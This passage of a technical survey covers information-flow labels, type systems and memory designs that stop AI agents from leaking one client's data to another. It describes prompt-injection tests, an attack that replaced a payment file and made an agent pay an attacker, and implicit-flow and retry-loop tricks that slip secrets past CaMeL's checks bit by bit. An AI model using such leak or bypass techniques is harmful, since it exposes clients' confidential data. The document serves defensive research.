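Later sessions read an agent's notes, so the labels on those notes have to last as long as the notes do. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), from the University of South Florida, is designed for this. It has the model write a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. A checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if any step breaks the policy. The plan is written in a small language with only six kinds of step, so the checker can examine each branch, and everything inside a branch takes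 on the label of the condition that leads to it. This addresses information flows through decisions, which FIDES leaves open.

SPA then saves each result's value, its label and a short description. A later plan can retrieve the value, and the original label comes back with it. For example, if the agent stores an invoice that only A may read and a later plan summarises it, only A may read the summary.

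Girrens and Wang designed SPA for one user's sequence of requests, and it would need changes before several clients could share a store. The model that writes the plan receives the descriptions of all stored results, without their labels. It would therefore receive a description such as "legal invoices for the purchase of S" when planning for B. If the model wrote that description directly into the plan, the text would take the label of B's request, and the checker would let it through.

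Flowsh, a command-line tool for agents, puts the label on the file itself. This fits agents whose memory is a directory of notes, like Anthropic's. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, run every command in a sandbox, where one monitor records the files it opens and another records the internet addresses it contacts. The command's label is

$$\ell_{\text{command}} = \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{arguments}} \sqcup \bigsqcup_{\text{files opened}} \ell(\text{file}) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{\text{sites contacted}} \ell(\text{site}).$$

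Flowsh stores this label in a small field that Linux keeps with each file the command created or changed, so the label survives new sessions and restarts. If the file already existed, Flowsh joins the old label with the new one. If the monitor misses a file access, Flowsh assumes the strictest label.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this labels too much. A file counts as an input even if the command opened it without reading it, or read it only after writing the output. Each file also has only one label. Suppose the firm keeps its shared lessons in one file that all clients' sessions may use, and the agent adds a line to it after reading A's ledger. The file's label tightens to {A}, and a session for B that opens the file, even just for the older lessons, can no longer write to B without someone's approval.

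Tightening a file's label can also leak information. Denning noted that when a file's class changes, a user may no longer be able to see it, and that this change itself conveys information. If B's agent suddenly can't use the lessons file, B has reason to suspect that it now contains something from another client.

### What the experiments tested

Most experiments with these systems test whether outsiders can hijack the agent by planting instructions in an email or web page. Few test whether one client's data reaches another client. Defenses against both problems use the same mechanisms, but their drawbacks have mostly been measured for labels that record whether data is trustworthy, and most of the successes are blocked attacks.

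Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, travel and banking. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every planted instruction and completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o. Girrens and Wang split the same tasks into several requests each, so that later requests needed earlier results. Turning on the label checks reduced attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%. The drop in completed tasks came mainly from the rule that untrusted data may not steer sensitive actions, so it is only weak evidence of how much keeping clients apart would reduce task completion.

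Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office-style tasks, running each three times. The agent completed 45 of 51 runs when an ideal reviewer was available to approve blocked actions, and 30 without one. Tasks that mixed untrusted and confidential data accounted for the whole drop, from 21 of 27 runs to 6. All 15 runs with trusted, confidential data succeeded without any approvals, but the policy in this test allows a network request if the recipient may read the data or if all the inputs are trusted. If a bookkeeping firm counts client A's email as trusted, this policy would let the agent send it to client B. Kim and colleagues say that a developer can remove the exception for trusted inputs, which would lead to more approval requests, but they did not measure how many.

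*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the client problem. It tests a personal assistant that holds private records while other people try to get them. The defence labels each record by owner and checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent has identified a privacy risk. Across eight attacks, it limited leakage to between 0 and 3.3% of the private items. It completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence. A separate language model still decides whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, so the result depends partly on that model's judgment. The experiment also tested one user's agent, not one that had learned from several clients.

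All these systems assume that the original labels are right. Labeling a client's own files is easy, since the software can label everything in A's folder {A}, but labeling documents that several people share is harder. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), on document retrieval, compared labels written by people with labels written by language models, using 2,520 possible information flows. It reports that the software made the correct decision every time with the human labels. With the models' labels, the software released between 9 and 64 flows that the policy forbids and refused between 26 and 100 that the policy permits. The models' judgments of how sensitive a document was agreed with the policy 78–86% of the time, but their lists of permitted readers matched in only 23–80% of cases. A firm that lets the agent label its own notes would be relying on it to list the permitted readers, the task the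 models did less accurately.

### A lesson that nobody may read

Suppose the tax portal rejects one return from A and one from B, and the agent compares the two records and writes a lesson: "The portal wants the day before the month." The lesson depends on data with the labels {A} and {B}, so its label is

$$\{A\} \sqcup \{B\} = \{A\} \cap \{B\} = \varnothing.$$

Nobody may read a lesson produced from the records of both A and B, not even A or B. The rule is correct by its own standards, because the lesson could reveal something about either client to the other, and the label cannot record that it doesn't.

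The same calculation applies to model weights. Training is a function whose inputs are the public data and every client's data, so for three clients the weights have the label

$$\ell(w) = \{A,B,C\} \cap \{A\} \cap \{B\} \cap \{C\} = \varnothing.$$

The weights are also an input to every answer, so each answer inherits the empty set, even if the prompt contains only a public question. FIDES avoids this because Costa and colleagues assume that the model is public, and Kim and colleagues make a similar assumption. The assumption is sound for a model trained on public text, but it fails once a provider retrains the model on clients' sessions, as Cursor does with its users' coding sessions. FIDES can then pass every check while the model repeats what it learned in training.

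Restrictions also build up when nothing is particularly secret. This is known as label creep (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024, *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*). Each join can leave a label unchanged or make it stricter, but never looser. If a firm with 40 clients has ten notes, each closed to a different client and open to the other 39, a summary of all ten is closed to ten clients. An agent that summarises its summaries will eventually produce text that it can't show to anyone.

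A job that merges duplicate notes across a memory store, like the one Anthropic offers, speeds this up. Under the rule Flowsh uses, running one such job on a store that mixes clients' notes would give every note in the new store the join of all the old labels. A firm can avoid this by running the job separately for each client, which keeps the labels usable but ends any learning across clients.

When Denning was writing, the usual way to stop a service program from leaking a customer's data was to make it forget everything when it finished the customer's job. She pointed out that a system with flow control can use labels to let the program keep whatever is not confidential. This still works for the bookkeeping agent. It could read the portal's published instructions at the start of a session, before it opens any client's file, and save the date format while its context is still public. It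 could not save the same fact after learning it from A's rejected return, so what it may remember depends on the order in which it reads things.

### Letting each client relax its own restriction

In 1997 Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed labels that also record who imposed each restriction. Each owner has a separate list of readers, and only people on every list may read the data. The lesson from A's and B's records would have the label {A: A; B: B}, meaning that A's list contains only A and B's list contains only B. No client is on both lists, so still nobody may read it. But A can now add names to its own list without asking B. If A adds B, B may read the lesson. If both clients add everyone, the lesson becomes public.

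This lets the client whose secret is at stake decide whether to release it, and it works well if a lesson has one or two sources. With a mixed lesson, though, A would like to see the text before agreeing to release it but isn't allowed to read it until B has added A to its list, and B is in the same position. Either they agree without looking, or someone they both trust, probably the firm, checks the text for them.

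The scheme needs consent from every client whose data trained the weights. Suppose a firm trains a model on 2,000 clients' data and 1,999 of them open their lists to everybody. If the last client's list contains only itself, it is the only client on all the lists, and so the only one the model can serve. To serve the others, the firm has to retrain the model without that client's data.

### The Chinese Wall

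Consultants had this problem long before AI agents, since a consultant who advises one bank learns things that a rival bank would like to know. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised the usual remedy as the Chinese Wall policy, which groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A consultant may start with any company, but after reading its files may not read those of another company in the same class. Consultants also may not write into one company's files if they can read another company's confidential data, unless someone has first disguised that data so that nobody can trace it to its source.

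Suppose B and C are rival wholesalers and A is in a different trade. An agent session that has opened B's ledger may open A's but not C's. If it opens A's, the writing rule prevents it from adding anything to either client's files. Under the strict policy, an agent that has to write can therefore work with only one client per session. A human consultant can't forget what they read about B, so the wall is a lasting restriction on their future work. An agent can start a new session with an empty context and take on C, provided that nothing it stored from B carries over.

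A provider could keep only the reading rule and let the agent learn from clients that don't compete. For weights, that would mean training several models, each on at most one client from every trade, so 12 models are enough if the largest trade has 12 firms. But each model would lose the experience of similar businesses, which is probably the most useful kind. This policy also fails to protect A, because A and B don't compete. B buys from the company that A wants to acquire, and the conflict classes would have to include that relationship before anyone outside A knew about it.

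### Counting only the inputs that mattered

Labels grow partly because of inputs that didn't affect the answer. If the agent had A's email in its context while it answered a question about the portal, the answer may not depend on the email. Siddiqui and colleagues try to remove such inputs. Their method runs the model on the full context and records the answer. For each looser label it considers, it then keeps only the documents that label allows and measures how much less likely the recorded answer becomes. If the drop is below a chosen tolerance, the method runs the model again on the reduced context and returns the new answer with the looser label.

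The second run matters for security because it generates the returned answer without the excluded documents. Siddiqui and colleagues found the exact best label in at least 75% of cases on all their datasets, which covered synthetic personal details, news articles and agent conversations. They prove that the search finds every best label if adding a document never makes the model worse. Because extra documents sometimes do make it worse, they call the search a heuristic in practice.

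The method requires extra model runs and works best with few distinct labels. A context with documents from 20 clients has over a million possible combinations to consider, but a firm that already knows it is answering B can test B's label alone. The result is then close to the access-limited retrieval that Wutschitz and colleagues tested. The choice of label still depends on the excluded documents. If the agent usually answers B but refuses on the day A's email matters, B can infer something from the refusal.

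Influence analysis can remove the empty label from the date-format lesson, since the agent could have written that lesson from the portal's instructions alone. It cannot do this for a lesson that needed both A's and B's records, because removing either client's records would change the lesson. The most valuable shared lessons are often of that kind, so they keep their empty label until someone decides to lift it. Applying the same test to weights would mean retraining the model without a client's data and comparing the results.

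GIF, short for Geometric Information Flow, replaces the yes-or-no question with a measurement. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, take one passage in the prompt, add small random changes to the numbers that represent it inside the model, and ask how much the next word fragment reveals about those changes. The answer is a quantity of information in bits. They can't compute it exactly for a large model, so they prove an approximate upper limit:

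$$I(U;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(I_d + \tau M) + o(\tau) \quad \text{as } \tau \to 0.$$

Here $U$ is the random change, $\tau$ is its variance, $Y$ is the next word fragment, and $I(U;Y)$ is the information that $Y$ carries about $U$. $I_d$ is the identity matrix, and the matrix $M$ measures how strongly each small change in the passage shifts the model's next-word probabilities. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$.

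Štorek and colleagues call the measure "locally sound", and "locally" is an important limit: the theorem covers only one fixed prompt, one passage, one word fragment of output, and changes close to zero. It gives no numerical limit on the error for a change of a given size. But replacing "A is acquiring S" with "A has called off the purchase of S" is a large change, and a reply to B contains hundreds of word fragments. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the mathematics, which does not certify any deployed model.

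Štorek and colleagues tested GIF as a detector of planted instructions and privacy leaks, and it caught nearly all the violations. Combined with a small language model that made the final decision, it matched or beat GPT-5.5 as a judge at less than an eightieth of the cost. To use GIF to limit leakage, though, the firm would have to choose a threshold and justify it. A threshold would probably let through the one-point shift in recommendations that noninterference forbids, and B can ask the same question many times. GIF also holds the model's weights fixed and measures only the prompt's influence, so its score excludes anything the model learned from A in training.

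## Type systems and machine-checked proofs for agent programs

Denning's rules for labels are plausible, but for twenty years nobody had a satisfactory proof that a program which obeys them doesn't leak secret data. *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) gave one by turning the rules into a type system, a set of rules that software checks before a program runs. Just as an ordinary type system rejects a program that tries to add a number to a word, this one rejects a program that could move secret data into a public variable.

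### A secret that no line copies

Suppose x is 1 if client A plans to buy supplier S, and 0 otherwise. Only A may read x, but anyone may read the variable y.

```
y := 0
if x = 1 then y := 1 else skip
send y to B
```

In Denning's example, y always ends up equal to x, even though no line copies x into y and "skip" does nothing. Researchers call this flow through a decision an implicit flow, and they call a direct copy such as y := x an explicit flow.

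To catch both kinds, Volpano and colleagues give every expression a security class τ. They give every command a type "τ cmd", which means that the command assigns only to variables of class τ or higher. In each rule below, the requirements stand above the line and the conclusion below it. The rule for an assignment is

$$\frac{y : \tau\ \text{var} \qquad e : \tau}{y := e \;:\; \tau\ \text{cmd}}$$

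and the rule for a conditional is

$$\frac{e : \tau \qquad c : \tau\ \text{cmd} \qquad c' : \tau\ \text{cmd}}{\text{if } e \text{ then } c \text{ else } c' \;:\; \tau\ \text{cmd}}$$

The first rule requires the variable and the expression to have the same class. A public expression may also count as secret, so public data can still be assigned to secret variables. The second rule requires both branches of a conditional to assign only to variables at least as secret as the condition.

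In the three-line program the condition is secret, so both branches need the type "secret cmd". The assignment y := 1 can't have that type because it writes to a public variable, so the checker rejects the program. It can do this without the value of x because it checks both branches in the program's text.

Volpano and colleagues prove that if a program passes the check and finishes from two starting states that agree on every variable of class τ or lower, the final states also agree on those variables. Changing A's data therefore can't change the final value of any variable that B may read.

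This result covers only runs that finish and, unlike Wutschitz and colleagues' definition, does not allow for random choices. Both limits matter for agents. Requiring only that the secret not change which outputs are possible would still allow leaks through their probabilities. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives an example in which one process writes a secret number from 1 to 100 into a public variable, another writes a random number from 1 to 100 into the same variable, and a coin flip decides which writes last. Every number can come out whatever the secret is, but the secret comes out with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200. The weaker requirement would rule out very little for a language model, which can produce almost any text with some tiny probability.

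### Checking before the run and tracking during it

FIDES and Flowsh track labels while the agent works, so they follow only the branch the program takes. Suppose a tracker runs the three-line program. If A is buying S, the program sets y to 1 under a secret condition, y gets A's label, and the tracker blocks the message. If A isn't buying S, the program skips that assignment, y stays public, and B receives a 0. B can therefore tell whether A is buying S from whether a message arrives.

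A tracker can close part of this gap by treating everything after the branch as secret, whichever way the branch went. The reason, according to lecture slides from Inria, the French computing institute, is that getting past the branch without an error is enough to reveal that x is 0. The drawback is label creep, since one look at A's data then restricts the rest of the run.

Checking beforehand avoids both problems, but an agent writes its program during the task, often in response to data it has just read, so there is little to check at the start. The developer can instead check each new piece of code just before it runs, track labels throughout, or do both.

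### Type-checking what the agent writes

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the developer writes the application in Haskell, a programming language whose types describe what code may do to the outside world as well as what it returns. The application asks the model for code of a particular type. A tool called Elba checks the model's code against that type, returns any error to the model for another try, and runs the code only if it passes. Agents needed 0.1 retries per call on average, and in 0.26% of runs the model repeatedly failed to produce code that passed.

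In one example, an agent may write only citations from a bibliographic database. The application gives these citations a special type, and only the function that fetches them can create a value of that type. If the agent makes up a citation, its code has the wrong type and never runs. Over 100 tasks, none of Elba's 925 citations had an invented author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 for an ordinary agent with web search.

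For policies such as "data from customer A should never be sent to customer B", Elba uses LIO, an existing Haskell library for information-flow control. LIO keeps one current label for the running computation and checks every write against it, much as FIDES does for a conversation. LIO can also run a sub-task separately and return its result as a sealed value with its own label. In the bookkeeping example, a sub-agent could read A's email and draft a reply to A, and the main agent could still write to B afterward. LIO makes these checks at run time, while the type checker ensures that the agent's code can't go around LIO.

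Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents this way. The proof replaces each call to an agent with ordinary code that prompts the model for a program, checks it and runs it.

Zhou and colleagues tested Elba on 21 office-chat tasks from AgentDojo. Depending on the model, it completed 14 to 18 tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them. CaMeL, an earlier defence, completed 13 to 17 without policies and 4 to 6 with them. In CaMeL, one model writes a program for the task before it sees any untrusted data, and a second model with no tools reads that data. Every model resisted all the planted instructions even without policies, so the researchers also ran a harsher test that forced Elba's sub-agents to obey the instructions. In that test, Elba resisted 58–85% of the attacks without policies and all of them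 with policies, but policies reduced the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%. As in most such tests, the attackers were outsiders, not other customers.

### The branch not taken

CaMeL tracks labels too, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that a variant of the three-line program gets past its checks. The variant needs a second variable, and in the bookkeeper's terms it looks like this:

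```
tmp := true
leak := true
if A is buying S then tmp := false
if tmp then leak := false
if leak then send a message to B
```

If A is buying S, the third line sets tmp to false and gives it A's label. The fourth line then does nothing, so leak stays true and public, and B gets the message. If A isn't buying S, the third line does nothing, so tmp stays true and public. The fourth line then sets leak to false, and B gets no message. This trick, which dates from 1974, lets B learn A's plan although the program passes every check.

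### Conversations that carry labels

Garby and colleagues instead propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and prove that every program in it respects its labels. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language whose programs consist of functions. LLMbda programs can also send the model a message, receive a reply, fork the conversation (continue in a temporary copy) and clear the conversation. A reply may be code, which LLMbda then runs.

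In LLMbda, as in FIDES, every conversation has a label that each reply inherits, so reading A's email restricts all later replies. A program can avoid this by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking about the email there. The answer carries A's label, but the main conversation's label doesn't change. CaMeL and FIDES build this isolation into their design, whereas in LLMbda the programmer decides where to use it.

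LLMbda also keeps a program-counter label, the join of the labels on everything that determined whether the program would reach the current step. Inside the branch "if A is buying S", this label includes A's restriction, and every value the program computes there inherits it. Code the model writes runs under the label of the conversation it came from. After the model has read A's email, everything its code computes always carries A's label, even if the email contained hidden instructions.

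The last rule, no-high-upgrade, stops a program from sending a message if the program-counter label is stricter than the conversation's label. Garby and colleagues show why the rule is needed with a program that tells the model to remember that x is false, then tells it to set x to true if a secret is true, and finally asks for x. If LLMbda let the second message through and made the conversation's label stricter to match, the conversation would become secret when the secret was true and stay public when it was false, so an observer could infer the secret from the label. LLMbda instead stops the run with an error.

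### What the theorem guarantees

In that example, the run stops if the secret is true and finishes if it is false, so the rule still leaks some information. The theorem therefore has to allow for differences in whether a run finishes, and Garby and colleagues report that defining this allowance for programs that make random choices was harder than they expected.

Let $\mu(q)$ be the probability that a run ends in $q$, one of the outcomes that an observer such as B can tell apart. Some runs stop with an error or never end, so these probabilities can add up to less than 1. Let $\nu$ be the same for a run whose inputs differ only in data B may not read. The two are compatible, written $\mu \smile \nu$, if some $\omega$ satisfies

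$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \nu(q) \le \omega(q), \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1.$$

This means that one could make the two distributions equal just by assigning outcomes to the runs that never finished. An observer who can't tell when a run fails to finish therefore can't tell the two apart. Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires

$$C_0 \sim_m C_1 \ \text{ and } \ e_0 \sim_m e_1 \implies [\![pc \vdash C_0, e_0]\!]_m \smile [\![pc \vdash C_1, e_1]\!]_m.$$

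Here $C$ is a conversation, $e$ is a program with its data, $pc$ is the program-counter label, and $m$ is the observer's label. The sign $\sim_m$ means "looks the same to this observer", and the double brackets stand for the distribution of outcomes.

The smallest possible $\omega$ takes the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome, so two distributions are compatible exactly when these larger values add up to at most 1. In the earlier example, a change in A's email shifts the agent's advice to B from 70% for signing and 30% for waiting to 69% and 31%. The larger values, 70% and 31%, add up to 101%, so the definition rules this out. If the changed email instead leads the agent to advise signing 60% of the time, advise waiting 30% of the time and stop with an error in the remaining 10%, the larger values are 70% and 30%. They add up to 100%, so the definition allows it. When every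 run finishes, the definition requires the probabilities to be equal, as Wutschitz and colleagues did.

The theorem holds for every observer and every program in the language, including programs that run code written by the model. Lean has checked the proof. Its central step is a modified way of running programs that skips a computation as soon as its label goes beyond what the observer may see and puts an empty value in its place. This version never uses the secret, so it gives the same distribution for both inputs. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so it can serve as the $\omega$ in the definition.

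The interpreter that runs the agent is also written in Lean. Garby and colleagues proved that its results follow the distribution in the theorem, assuming the probabilities of the model's replies depend only on the conversation. The proof covers both the agent's design and the software that calls the model, but not the network request itself.

### From one bit to the whole secret

How often runs fail to finish limits how much the theorem lets through. Write $\text{div}(\mu)$ for the probability that a run doesn't finish. Garby and colleagues prove that

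$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \;\le\; \frac{\text{div}(\mu) + \text{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

In the example with 10% errors, both sides equal 5%, counting only the answers of runs that finish. A client can usually also see when a run gives no answer. Under the same definition, the difference can then be as large as the larger of the two failure probabilities, here 10%. In the program about x, one run always fails and the other never does, so an observer who sees the failure learns the secret for certain.

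A one-bit leak like this can grow, as CaMeL's second gap shows. CaMeL runs the agent's program in an interpreter that tracks labels, but if the program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter tries again. Whether a policy check stopped the attempt can depend on a secret, but the loop does not label that information. An attacker who can influence the attempts can make each one test a different bit of the secret.

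Smith's tutorial has a short program with the same structure. It goes through a secret number bit by bit, causes an error whenever the current bit is 0, catches the error and moves on. After 30 rounds it has the whole number. Thirty bits can distinguish more than a billion values, enough to find the price A will pay for S to the dollar if it is below a billion dollars.

LLMbda closes this gap by making the retry loop part of the language. A policy violation ends the whole program, and no code can catch it. Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, therefore practises on made-up data until its program works, then writes a final version for the real data.

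The theorem still covers only one run at a time, and a patient client could get the same effect as the loop by opening many sessions. If B can open 30 sessions that each fail or finish depending on a different bit of A's secret, B learns 30 bits. A low average failure rate wouldn't prevent this, because the limit on leakage depends on how often B's chosen requests fail. The firm could investigate clients whose sessions fail unusually often, but it would be safer to keep A's data out of B's sessions altogether, as access-limited retrieval does.

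### Changing one half of a label

Agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda splits each label into an integrity part, which records how far to trust the data, and a confidentiality part, which records who may read it. Its "endorse" command changes only the integrity part. For example, an agent can have an isolated model sort an incoming email into one of a fixed set of categories, endorse the category, and use it as the subject of a reply. The sender can influence which category appears but can't insert text.

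Garby and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem, insulated noninterference, for observers who ignore the integrity part. It shows that no endorsement can cause a secret to leak, no matter how careless it is or what untrusted text an attacker supplies. So the bookkeeping agent could decide to trust a message from the tax portal without changing what B can learn about A.

The proof also works with the two parts swapped. The swapped version has a command that releases secrets (declassification) and guarantees that releasing them doesn't damage integrity. It no longer limits what B learns about A, so it can't help the firm decide which lessons are safe to release.

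### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each, and ran everything three times. The table combines their results for up to three models per agent.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 31–36 of 48 | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori without endorsement | 26–30 of 48 | 0 of 864 |
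| CaMeL without label checks | 32–34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with label checks | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without label checks, and about twice as many as CaMeL with them. Garby and colleagues deliberately gave Randori's tools less strict policies than CaMeL's, which explains part of the advantage. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had asked the agent to make the payment specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Randori endorsed the contents, as the task required, and paid the attacker.

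The results are good evidence that an agent can do useful work under a proved system of labels, but weaker evidence that the labels stop attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the agent's program had no reason to use, so it would normally fail even without labels. CaMeL let through fewer than 1% of the attacks even with its label checks off. One of Randori's rules is the kind that would protect A, since it requires the recipient of a payment to be allowed to read the amount, subject and date. But all the data belonged to a single user, so no test had a second client whose data that rule had to protect.

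### When A's data has changed the model

The theorem contains a fixed model $M$, which gives the probability of every reply to every conversation. It holds for any $M$, but the two runs it compares use the same one. Now suppose the provider retrains the model on its clients' sessions. If A's data is $a$, the result is a model $M_a$, and if A's data had been $a'$, the provider would have got a different model, $M_{a'}$. To protect A, a proof would have to compare B's session under the two models:

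$$[\![pc \vdash C, e]\!]^{M_a}_m \quad \text{with} \quad [\![pc \vdash C, e]\!]^{M_{a'}}_m.$$

The theorem is correctly proved in Lean, but it does not cover this comparison. As with FIDES, every check can pass while the model repeats to B what it learned from A in training, because both the conversation's label and the program-counter label are public. Zhou and colleagues' proof has the same limit, because it treats the model as an arbitrary but fixed function from prompts to programs.

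A provider could make the theorem cover the weights by starting every conversation with the training data's label, but then no client could read any reply, as the earlier calculation for weights showed. A useful guarantee has to compare models trained on different data and allow them to differ slightly. Differential privacy does this, and some type systems can check it by adding up the privacy loss from each step of a program.

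The theorem does cover lessons that the agent keeps as labelled values, because the shared store is then part of the program's data, $e$. Two stores that differ only in lessons with A's label look the same to B, so the theorem limits what B can learn about those lessons. The limit also applies to any summary or code that the model writes after reading one of those lessons.

This is useful only if the developer organises the store carefully. When an LLMbda program appends an item to a list, the whole list takes the join of all the labels inside it, so a single lesson from A would close a shared list to B. The program can instead build a record with a separate field for each client, because each field keeps its own label. A lesson that draws on both A's and B's data still gets a label that nobody satisfies.

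Garby and colleagues also assume that all data sources are inside the program. A store kept on disk between sessions is outside it, so the firm has to trust the software that saves and reloads the labels.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about persistent memory, but its purpose is to keep planted notes from steering the agent, not to prevent leaks between clients. The main model can't read notes that came from web pages or tools until a person or another model approves the exact text. If two runs have the same user input and the approval step shows and decides the same things in both, the agent behaves the same way, however much the unapproved notes differ. Lean has checked the core of the proof, which covers one user's memory over any number of steps. PerMIT also shares notes between users once enough users have approved the text, but a note about A's purchase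 could be accurate, pass every approval and still give away A's secret.

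## Deciding which lessons may leave a client

A lesson drawn from both A's and B's records carries a label that allows no client to see it. Type systems and proofs ensure that an agent obeys this label, but they don't show whether the firm should loosen it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, proposes that a write to a shared store may keep or narrow the audience of a piece of information but must never silently widen it. A lesson that leaves a client reaches a wider audience, so under this rule the firm must declassify it openly.

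### What, who, where and when

In *Dimensions and Principles of Declassification* (2005), Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sorted earlier theoretical work by what information a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when. A rule that controls only one of these can still allow information to leak through the others.

Limiting what people learn from a release is hard because they combine it with what they already know. Suppose the firm lets the agent tell clients the average discount that S gives, and only A and B buy from S. B knows its own discount, so it can work out A's exactly.

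The client whose secret is at stake should approve the release, as with Myers and Liskov's labels. Who can influence the decision also matters, because if instructions hidden in one of B's documents can make the agent release A's notes, B effectively controls the release, whoever formally approved it.

The firm can check releases only if they all pass through one known part of its software and the model cannot loosen a label anywhere else.

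Some secrets expire, so the timing of a release matters. A's purchase of S, for example, will be harmless to reveal once A has announced it. Taking back a release is harder, because agents build new lessons on old ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which harmful skills had fed into later ones. Deleting the original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also deleting all the skills built on them didn't recover the rest in full.

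Sabelfeld and Sands also ask that a permitted release never hide a forbidden one. For example, an agent might record that "the portal requires dates with the day before the month, as we found when filing the papers for A's purchase of S." Permission to release the date format doesn't cover the secret purchase.

### How MIXUA splits a task record

MIXUA, the memory system that Wang and colleagues built at Amazon, tries to separate the two automatically. For each lesson $e$, it aims to satisfy

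$$\text{Aud}(e) \subseteq G(e) \cap D(e).$$

Here $\text{Aud}(e)$ is the set of readers, $G(e)$ is the set for whom the lesson is valid, and $D(e)$ is the set it can reach without exposing its source. Each member of these sets is a user paired with an agent, where an agent is a particular model in a particular harness.

After each round of tasks, a language model called the splitter reads the full record of each task and sorts every detail worth keeping into one of two streams. The reusable stream gets technical lessons, worded so that other users can apply them. The splitter generalises identifying details, so a file path that contains a user's name becomes a placeholder. The protected stream gets facts about the user rather than the task, such as an employer or a preferred report format. Passwords and identity numbers should go into neither stream.

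Two writers then turn the streams into lessons, each seeing only one stream. The software labels each lesson by the stream it came from, so the writers can't label their own work. Each lesson goes into one of four scopes.

| Scope | Who can read it | Example for the bookkeeping firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | One user, with one agent | A wants shorter replies from this agent |
| User | One user, with any agent | A wants its reports as spreadsheets |
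| Agent | Every user of one agent | This agent often forgets to attach receipts |
| Global | Everyone | The portal wants the day before the month |

Lessons from the protected stream may go only into the pair and user scopes. An optional review then reads the whole store, moves lessons whose scope seems too narrow or too wide, and merges duplicates. It is not allowed to move protected lessons into the agent or global scope. Before the next task, the software retrieves the most relevant lessons from the four scopes that the user and agent may read.

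Most of this is ordinary access control, which software can enforce reliably, but the split is the weak point. Under Denning's rules, everything derived from A's record has the label {A}, and the splitter loosens that label for everything it puts in the reusable stream. In Wang and colleagues' experiments the splitter was Claude Opus 5, so one model's reading of the record decided what counted as A's secrets. If it classed "this law firm's invoices relate to buying a supplier" as a reusable bookkeeping tip, the rule for protected lessons would no longer apply to it. The later models might still notice the problem, but nothing guarantees that they will.

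The review allows another, smaller implicit flow. It reads every user's protected lessons when it decides which other lessons to widen, and its instructions say to treat the same fact under two scopes as a reason to widen both. The text of A's private lessons stays with A, but those lessons can affect whether B sees some other lesson.

MIXUA also assumes that every private fact belongs to exactly one user. But A's planned purchase is S's secret too, and S might be a client of the same firm.

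### What clients gain from sharing

Wang and colleagues tested MIXUA with five invented users and seven agents on public benchmark tasks, mostly programming. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of memory added to the pass rate after the first round.

| Memory | All tasks | Tasks that only other users with other agents had tried |
|---|---|---|
| One store per user and agent | 4.3 | 1.6 |
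| One store per user | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| One global store | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| MIXUA with review | 16.3 | 13.9 |

Giving each user a separate store keeps clients strictly apart, but it lowered performance by about 7.5 points on these tasks. That figure probably overstates the loss for most businesses, because 149 of the 171 attempts in the second round repeated a task from the first, so an agent with a shared store could often look up how somebody else had solved the same problem.

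In a second experiment that assigned tasks at random, MIXUA gained 10.1 points on tasks that nobody had tried before, compared with 5.5 for one global store. With a larger population of 100 users, MIXUA gained 5.8 points and the global store 7.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Sharing helps most when a client has little experience of its own. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called ShareMem on recorded website tasks. When users had no experience of the website, shared lessons raised the proportion of correct steps from 43.1% to 47.2%. The gain fell to 1.3 points when users had such experience for about half the tasks, and it vanished when they had it for nearly all of them. A bookkeeping firm's newest client would therefore benefit the most, while a client of ten years might accept the risk of a leak for almost no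 benefit.

### Private facts and private habits

To test for leaks, Wang and colleagues planted private facts in the folders where the agents worked. Each invented user had nine pieces of identifying information and 14 other facts on topics such as health and religion. The researchers used a real person's answers to a Pew Research Center survey to decide which of the 14 were private, so a topic could be private for one user and not for another. They put the facts in files with ordinary names, such as form.txt for a half-finished loan application.

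Agents using MIXUA opened a planted file in 11–26% of attempts. In one case, an agent copied the name, birth date and address from a passport-renewal worksheet into its task record. The splitter kept these details out of both streams, while two lessons from the same task later helped other users. The researchers then probed the memories about 18,000 times for each of four versions of MIXUA. Three versions had no private facts in a forbidden scope, and the fourth version had four such facts, a rate of 0.02%.

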